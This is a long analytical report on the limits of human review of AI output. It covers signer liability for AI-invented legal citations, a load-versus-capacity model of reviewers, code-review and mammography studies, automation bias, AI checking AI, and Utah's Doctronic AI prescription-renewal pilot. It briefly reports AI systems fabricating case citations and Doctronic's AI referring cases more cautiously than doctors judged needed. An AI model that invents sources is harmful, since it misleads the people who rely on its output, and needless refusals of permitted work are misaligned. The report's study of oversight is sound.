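A firm's own policy can also shift blame onto an individual. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court that spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court instead ordered the lawyer who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 personally. This follows naturally from a duty to make "reasonable efforts", because a policy is good evidence of effort whether or not anyone follows it. Still, this lawyer could have corrected the filing. After learning that quotations in it did not exist, he removed the quotation marks and left the false account of the cases in place.

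The usual reply to Elish is that liability makes signers check. The signer is the last person who can stop a bad filing, and often the person who can do it most easily. If the AI company paid for every invented case, lawyers would have less reason to look the cases up. No study has compared similar lawyers under lighter and heavier penalties, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The reply is convincing for citations, which a lawyer who fears a fine can check in an afternoon. It is much weaker when the AI works too fast for the signer to follow or the work requires knowledge the signer lacks, since a larger fine doesn't make anyone better able to judge the work. Such a signer can refuse the job, charge extra for the risk, or sign and hope the work is correct. Charging for the risk may still be worthwhile because it leaves an injured client with someone to sue, but it makes the signer an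 insurer rather than a supervisor. The developer is usually better placed to reduce the errors, but Rule 5.3 imposes duties only on lawyers.

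## How much AI work people can review and sign

Even a signer who understands the work has limited time to check it. If AI lets other people produce work faster than the signer can read it, the signer can keep approving it long after they have stopped really checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) presents a small model of this problem in institutions such as patent offices and courts.

### When load outgrows capacity

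Let V be the number of items that arrive for review in a period, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Review can be substantive only if

V × L ≤ C

The supervisory load is V × L. A partner who has 20 hours a week to check contracts and spends half an hour on each can check 40. If 80 arrive, the partner has to leave half of them unread or give each one 15 minutes.

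Suppose an office has 1,000 hours of review time a month and needs only 500. Its review load grows by 30% a year, and each year it hires enough people to add 100 hours of review time a month.

| Year | Load (hours a month) | Capacity (hours a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 650 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 845 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,099 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 1,428 | 1,400 |

The office starts with twice the time it needs and runs out during the fourth year. Hiring adds 100 hours every year, but the load grows by 30% a year, which is 150 hours in the first year and about 330 in the fourth.

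To put this generally, let g be the load's annual growth rate, s the starting capacity divided by the starting load, and a the capacity added each year as a fraction of the starting capacity. Load catches up with capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + at)

The left side rises by the same amount every year. On the right side, ln(s) is fixed and ln(1 + at) rises more and more slowly, so the left side eventually overtakes the right, however large the head start is.

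The time until overload depends on the logarithm of capacity, so adding capacity delays overload by relatively little. With the load growing 30% a year and no further hiring, doubling capacity delays overload by ln(2) ÷ ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Doubling it again adds another 2.6. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years, whereas slowing growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the remaining time.

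The result depends on capacity growing linearly. If capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, the load never catches up. Naito doubts that a human workforce could grow that way, and assumes that better tools raise reviewers' speed only by a limited factor. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, because if tools cut the time per item by 23% every year, the load would stay about the same even if volume rose 30% a year. Naito found no direct evidence on how the time per item is changing.

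Naito also calls the model an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Naito has not fitted it to any office's records, and the 30% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The evidence on volume is patchy. Researchers who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background, but that was a single increase and may not repeat every year. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, but that is only one month of data.

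Naito limits the argument to fields that meet four conditions:

- Errors can cause severe or irreversible harm.
- No mechanical or formal check can establish that the work is correct.
- A human reviewer, or the organization using the AI, answers for errors that come to light.
- Anyone may submit work, so output can grow faster than review capacity.

Patent examination, academic peer review and the courts, whose dockets are growing, meet all four conditions. A hospital that reads its own patients' scans does not, because the number of patients limits the number of scans.

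Hiring only delays overload, so Naito would also limit what reaches reviewers. The preprint server arXiv now accepts at most two submissions a month from each person, and California similarly limits how many larger small claims a person can file. Such caps encourage people to make each submission longer, so Naito would also require submitters to spend more time on unusually complex ones, for example by waiting at an office that checks identity. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the combination delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Most simulated cases lose that advantage if submitters learn to get around the complexity measure within about six years.

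These limits make people wait, which Naito acknowledges is hardest on those who are disabled, poor or far from an office. A cap on court work is also harder to justify, because access to the courts is a right.

### Code review at a software company

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. Code review inside a company falls outside Naito's scope because the company controls who can submit pull requests, but its reviewers can still be overwhelmed. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large multinational software company. In July and August they surveyed others there and analysed 2,590 responses.

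Seventy-one percent of reviewers said they now concentrate more on higher-level questions such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. AI makes this possible by removing many small faults before a person reviews the work. Some reviewers also had little choice, because they could no longer read everything closely.

The burden of reviewing code had also grown. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60% of respondents said they more often saw changes that were too large, and 13% said less often. Nearly half (49%) said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said less often. Keeping up with the volume was harder for 56% and easier for 22%. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

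Another reviewer used to check changes less closely when they came from people who usually wrote good code. Now any of those people might have pasted in an AI system's work without reading it, so every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. Not knowing who wrote something can therefore raise L even for careful authors.

82% of respondents had also used AI to help with reviewing. Among those asked, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use in review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

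These answers can both be true if each review takes less time but the number and size of the changes grow faster. They are self-reports, though, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses. Among remedies other than AI, respondents most often chose self-review by the author before submission as one of the most helpful. This moves some of the work from the reviewer, who is the bottleneck, to the author.

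### Pull requests written by AI

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by AI agents than on code written by people. That is a modest increase in the work per pull request, so a large rise in the number of pull requests would add more to reviewers' workload than the extra rounds.

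In the same records, developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. This may explain why AI reviewers have not relieved the pressure, since someone still had to sort through the unadopted suggestions or ignore them.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the lower merge rate to noisy AI comments, but it measured noise only in pull requests that were closed without merging, so it cannot show that the merged ones had less. The rates may instead differ because maintainers chose to review the changes they already wanted.

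### Breast screening with 44% less reading

In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in the early results, about 90% of scans went to a single reader.

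AI-supported mammography screening reduced the reading workload by 44% in one trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the earlier ones.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
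|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the most important test of the lighter reading. They appear after a clear screening result and before the next round, so they include cancers that the readers missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Before the results came in, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI support. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI support was acceptably safe by that standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The trial did not measure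 deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

Radiologists also have to examine the women whom the programme calls back, so reading mammograms is only part of their work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* estimates that if callbacks rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than replacing one of the two readers with AI saves. MASAI avoided such a large rise, with interim callback rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

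The trial succeeded in reducing human review, and Naito's model helps explain why the reduction may last. The number of women due for screening hardly grows, so Sweden can keep most of the 44% cut in workload. If the workload grew 30% a year, it would return to its original level in a little over two years. A radiologist still read every scan, but most women no longer got a second opinion. A two-year follow-up could show whether that harmed them.

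AI can also speed up legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt-collection paperwork with an AI tool that pointed them to the relevant passages. They worked 24% to 34% faster, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

### Automation bias and nominal approval

People may also agree with a machine too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

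Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The AI had marked nothing in those cases, and the readers seem to have taken that as reassurance.

The experiment was small and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so its figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. Its results are consistent with MASAI, because an AI system can make readers worse on the few cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall.

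Training may not be enough to prevent the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

People also err by rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with people at West Point, the US military academy. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the West Point group, and both groups were more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. Reviewers like these would catch many errors but would also reject good work.

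Review becomes nominal when people keep approving work without scrutinizing it, whether because they trust it or because they lack time. Outsiders can find this hard to notice. Suppose an office receives 1,000 items a month, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume triples at the same error rate and the hurried reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, they catch 45 and miss 105. The office records slightly more caught errors than before, even though more than ten times as many get through.

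There is some evidence from patent offices that people check work less carefully when they have less time. Naito cites a study of American examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In a similar failure in court, a Georgia trial judge's order relied on nonexistent decisions cited in a lawyer's filing, until an appeals court threw the order out.

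### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in every 1,000 documents and a reviewer checks 20 documents a day. The reviewer will encounter a serious error about once every ten working weeks. The rest of the checks find nothing, which gives the reviewer good reason to look less carefully next time. Naito cites visual search experiments which found that people miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

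Naito cites an economic model in which employers must pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. This is partly because employers have fewer chances to catch a supervisor who has stopped checking.

A more accurate system can let fewer errors through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 4% of documents contain errors and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, 1% of documents go out wrong. If only 1% contain errors and reviewers catch one in five, 0.8% go out wrong. But total harm can still rise if the volume of work grows. In Naito's example, AI triples the applications to a safety agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals go up by half.

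### Human verification as the limiting resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the idea to almost all work. They argue that as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the main limit on growth becomes "human verification bandwidth", meaning people's capacity to check results and take responsibility for them.

Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the work. The cost of automation falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost of verification depends on experts' wages and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A programmer can often tell within minutes that a change has failed, but a board may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound. A company pays for verification only if it costs less than the company is willing to spend, which depends largely on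 how much of the cost of a failure the company would bear.

Naito's reviewers want to check the work but run out of time. In the economists' model, some companies never pay for the review time needed, because other people bear much of the harm when unchecked work fails.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, while senior experts' corrections become training data for systems that may replace those experts. Among Newman's respondents, 62% described part of this when they said that reviewing colleagues' code now felt less like mentoring.

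The paper is theoretical and does not measure verification costs across the economy. It offers a plausible account of why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on checking remaining slow and human, and MASAI is a counterexample, at least for reading scans. Whether there will be many more depends on how well the substitutes for human checking work.

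### Letting AI check AI

A second AI system can check the work instead of a person, but it helps much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the first system makes errors in 5% of documents. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 0.5% of documents wrong. If the checker uses the same model and catches only 20%, 4% are still wrong, even though every document has been checked. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports that Catalini calls the result a false sense of confidence.

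It is not easy to tell which kind of checker one has. A common method is to plant errors and count how many the checker catches, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that this can make the checker look better than it is.

Naito objects more broadly that an accountable person who relies on an unverified checker "certifies what has not been reviewed". This is correct for a checker nobody has tested, but it does not rule out all AI checking. In MASAI, nobody confirmed the AI's risk score for each woman before sending her scan to a single reader. The researchers instead tested the whole arrangement against later diagnoses, which took years but did not require a second human opinion on every scan. Courts and law firms rarely have such a clear outcome to test against, because a brief can lose for reasons unrelated to its quality.

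A useful checker must also pass the right cases to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second system was probably better at flagging its own doubtful answers. For an overloaded office, that could matter more than a slight gain in accuracy.

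### Formal proofs and samples

Formal verification avoids shared blind spots because a simple, trusted program checks every step of a proof. A mathematician can know that a proof is valid without understanding how an AI system found it, and the same method can prove that software meets a precise specification. Catalini and colleagues treat mathematical proofs as a case where checking takes far less work than full understanding, and Naito's model excludes work that a machine can verify.

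Someone still has to check that the specification describes what people want. Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs and can also miss what people want. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after the change had gone in. Most medical and legal judgments have no formal specification, but partial checks can still save time, for instance by confirming that every case cited in a brief exists.

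Sampling needs no specification, and Catalini and colleagues think it is inevitable as volume grows. But it requires many audits when errors have to be very rare. If q is the highest error rate a reviewer can accept, *Counting the Bandages* recommends roughly 3 ÷ q audits without an error before anyone claims that a type of task needs no review. A reviewer who can accept one error in 100 would need about 300 audits, and one who can accept only one in 1,000 would need about 3,000. At ten minutes each, 3,000 audits take 500 hours.

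Reviewing only a sample suits routine work in which a single mistake is tolerable, but it doesn't protect someone whose file has an error and falls outside the sample. The signer is also vouching for the process rather than each document, which will not satisfy a rule that requires someone to review every document.

### Insurance and dropping human review

Catalini expects companies to sell "liability as a service", in which the provider of an AI system promises to pay if the system's work goes wrong. A customer with that promise has less reason to check everything. The provider has a strong reason to find out how often its system fails, and can do so better than most individual customers can.

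Insurance against AI errors works best for losses that money can repair, such as a tenant's loss from a missed deadline, rather than a death. Its price also depends on a record of past failures, and a new model has almost no record. A single fault might affect thousands of customers at once, so the provider needs enough capital to pay many claims at the same time. Catalini and colleagues expect a few large firms to dominate for this reason. Insurance also doesn't satisfy a law that requires a licensed person's approval.

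Some companies have already dropped human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, requires human review of every pull request.

Medicine offers better evidence for leaving people out of some decisions. In a trial with 900 people who had diabetes, an autonomous system looked for diabetic eye disease without a specialist at the clinic checking its results. Sánchez reports that it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed for FDA approval. In a different trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so leaving the final answer to the doctors made the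 results worse on those cases.

That second trial used only six written cases and no real patients. The eye-screening result is a stronger reason to remove a reviewer, because the system answered one narrow question and the researchers could check its answers against a reliable diagnosis. Naito would object that a system that makes fewer errors than people can still cause more harm if its use grows fast enough. That concern is fair, but a full accounting would also include the disease that the additional screening finds.

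Few software projects have written rules on AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests get no review. A software project can choose to accept this for its own code, but a clinic has no authority to waive the requirement that a prescription have a prescriber.

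## Letting AI perform reserved acts

A clinic can't waive the rule that a prescription needs a prescriber, but a state can promise not to enforce it, as Utah has done for a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Governments can also let AI perform a reserved act by clearing the software as a medical device, licensing a firm whose named staff answer for the software's work, or licensing the AI system itself.

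| Route | Example | Who grants it | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiving a rule | Prescription renewals in Utah | A state office | The company, though its terms of service dispute this |
| Clearing the software as a device | Screening for diabetic eye disease | The FDA | The maker and the clinic |
| Licensing a firm | Garfield.Law in England | A professional regulator | The firm and its named solicitors |
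| Licensing the AI itself | Bills and proposals only | A state, in most proposals | Unsettled |

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which screened 900 people with diabetes in the trial described earlier. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No specialist looks at the pictures first, so the software makes a diagnosis that would otherwise need a trained clinician.

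The system is authorized to look for only one disease, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. It will not detect glaucoma in a patient who also has that condition. Treatment still requires a doctor. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's errors, so an injured patient could sue the company as well as the clinic.

This kind of clearance would be much harder to get for a chatbot that handles dozens of conditions, since the maker would need evidence for each one. A new version of the model may also need a new review, unless the FDA has agreed to the changes in advance.

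### Garfield.Law

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to do its legal work. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims process. Its software writes a first reminder letter for £2 and can also prepare the claim form and the papers for trial.

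Conducting litigation for someone else is a reserved activity, so a software company without authorization could sell the letters but not run the case. The regulator licensed the firm rather than the software. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm. The client approves each step. The software does not suggest case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations. Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and only samples later.

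This route needed no new law, and a badly served client has the same remedies as any other firm's client. But Garfield's solicitors can review only a limited amount of work, so the firm can grow only if checking a sample of it is good enough. Small debt claims are a sensible place to try this, because they resemble one another and the worst outcome is usually lost money. Such a firm would be harder to set up in most American states, which bar non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm.

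### Utah's promise not to enforce the law

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government suspends or does not enforce certain rules for an approved trial. Under the Utah Code, the office can agree to let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it.

Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, signed such an agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The agreement's public text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), allows Doctronic's AI to send a Utah pharmacist authorization for a renewal. The state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlawful conduct in authorizing renewals,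 as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

The division similarly promises Doctronic's doctors that they can be the "named prescriber" on a renewal without dealing with the patient, and that it will not discipline them for relying on the AI in this way. A prescription may therefore carry the name of a doctor who has not considered it.

A promise not to punish gives the company permission to act, but it is less clear that it gives an AI system the power to issue a valid prescription. The agreement also binds only the state licensing division, so patients keep every right to sue and federal law still applies.

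The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the office or the company can end it at any time. The first 12 months ended in late October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still available in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### How a patient gets a refill

A patient first proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has had, what else they take, and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask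 for a doctor at any point.

The AI cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The original list had about 190 drugs, including contraceptive pills, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Americans can buy some drugs on the list, such as vitamin C and melatonin, without a prescription.

Each renewal costs $4. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic says the fee covers checking the patient's identity and retrieving medical records. But Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, had promised users a free identity check. A patient whom the AI does not clear can get a free video visit.

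### Which phase the pilot has reached

Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. In Phase 1 a Doctronic doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In Phase 2 the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In Phase 3 no doctor looks at an ordinary renewal by default, though the company must review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

The agreement sets Phase 1 at the first 250 patients and Phase 2 at the next 1,000. In later accounts, these numbers apply to each group of drugs, which is much stricter. With nine groups, Phase 1 would take 2,250 reviews and Phase 2 another 9,000. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to reach 250 refills in each of the nine groups before leaving Phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter Phase 2, with checks on only 10%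 of cases.

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August, seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Figures published on October 22 by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER make it very unlikely that the whole pilot had moved on by the end of September. Nonalgorithmic recounts that patients had made 2,317 refill requests since January and that the AI had completed fewer than 600, so at most two of the nine drug groups could have reached 250 completed refills. Even if every request counted, all nine groups could have reached 250 only if the requests were spread almost perfectly evenly among them.

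At under 67 completed refills a month, reaching 2,250 would take almost three years, longer than the agreement can last even with its extension. Demand may grow, and the state may let popular groups such as blood-pressure drugs advance separately. But the refill rate did not support what Doctronic told reporters in July, that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In Phase 1, however, a licensed doctor has approved each refill before it went out. So far, Utah has mostly tested a supervised assistant, which existing rules nearly allow anyway.

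### Why the agreement rate is both 91% and 97%

Doctronic has published two figures for how often doctors agree with its AI, 91% and 97%, both from the same five months of data. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommendations.

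At those rates, 1,000 requests would go like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommends renewal and the first doctor agrees | 655 |
| The AI recommends renewal and only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| The AI recommends renewal and neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| The AI declines and the doctor agrees | 193 |
| The AI declines and the doctor thinks it too cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement with a doctor. Only cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 as well. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but second opinions on only the disputed cases cannot establish this.

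The journalists' figures suggest a similar error rate. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern, which is a little over 2% if doctors reviewed just under 600. These disagreements do not necessarily mean that patients were harmed, since a doctor could stop the renewal in Phase 1. The company reports no adverse events. Its own analyses rated the early disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

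A rate of 2% or 3% would matter more in Phase 3. If 3% of 1,000 automatic renewals were ones that no doctor would approve, a 10% sample would include, on average, three of those 30. The 250 reviews in each drug group are also too few to rule out a rare danger. Even if doctors found no serious errors in them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

So far, the AI has more often been too cautious than too lenient, with about four needless referrals for every renewal that neither doctor supported. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the service more useful, but it could also let through more renewals that doctors would have stopped, so the agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply.

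All of these data come from the company, whose own doctors did the reviewing. In March, Stanford Law School's commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, with ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. There is even less evidence of benefit. In the spring the state had only anecdotes about help at night and in several languages, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

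### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. On April 20 (March, according to the Associated Press), 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes their argument that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

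In an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Speaking for himself, Smith said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes his fear that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths."

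The state responded the day after the letter with the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot, saying that patients were already getting the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every refill. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have drafted the letter in a public meeting. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, made much the same defence in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), pointing to the doctors in the first phase and continued medical involvement after it.

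This is a good answer about Phase 1 but a weak one about Phase 3, which worried the board. The state's stronger protection is its power to delay the later phases or cancel the agreement. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards.

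The Stanford commentary noted that doctors also use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in for a check-up. Utah partly preserves these check-ups by limiting how many times the AI can renew a drug before the patient sees a clinician. How often patients still come in will depend on the limit for each drug.

### Missing records

Four researchers made a more technical criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on August 31. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's AI has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. The system's rules for passing a case to a doctor depend on the information it has. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and answer every question honestly, and without those records the chatbot would have no basis for passing the case to a doctor.

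The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered this problem in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It weighed requiring access to the patient's full health record, encouraging it, and leaving the pilot unchanged, and recommended encouraging it. Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and would note the reason if they declined both. A strict requirement would shut out many people with no regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate and may need the service most.

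The office's best argument is that ordinary refills are not as careful as critics imply. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little study of each one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own records. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that many human prescribers do not meet. Patients also suffer when they run out of medicine, and the office cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Only some of those deaths involve difficulty getting a refill, which Pavelle estimates accounts for about 30% of the problem.

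The comparison has limits, as the office acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Old test results are also most useful in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

A second argument in the memorandum is less convincing. The office reasons that records matter less here because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same document it proposes up-to-date blood tests for patients on certain blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. Nonalgorithmic points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and a heart-failure drug on the list also need blood tests. For such drugs, requiring a recent result before renewal would be safer than asking the patient to report one, and everyone else could still use the service.

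### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a human doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can identify the doctor, complain to the licensing board and make a claim on the doctor's insurance. When an automated renewal is wrong, five parties are involved and each can blame another. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article lists them as the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

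Doctronic's terms made this worse. In May they disclaimed malpractice liability and any doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's office objected that Doctronic was exercising clinical judgment and should be accountable for it. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The August critique still described terms that capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration, so either the changes had not taken effect or the critique was based on an earlier version.

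The agreement also makes things harder for an injured patient by excusing Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available. The system must log its decisions for review, but a patient may find the log harder to get than an ordinary chart.

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello points out that courts have hardly begun to decide who is liable when medical AI is wrong, mostly because nobody has brought the question to court. Doctronic would settle most of the problem without waiting for a ruling if it clearly stated that it takes responsibility for every renewal, as Digital Diagnostics has done for its eye screening.

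### Utah's later pilots

Utah's experiments began before Doctronic and have spread since. The office already had agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with the dental company Dentacor. The dental trial tests whether hygienists with an AI tool for reading X-rays can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

In April 2026 Utah let Legion Health's AI renew a limited set of psychiatric medicines that a clinician had already prescribed, again with staged review (TechRepublic, 2026, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*). On October 5 the state announced more pilots, covering renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that this round has outside evaluators, which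 the Doctronic pilot lacked at its launch. The companies now include Nolla and August AI, and two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

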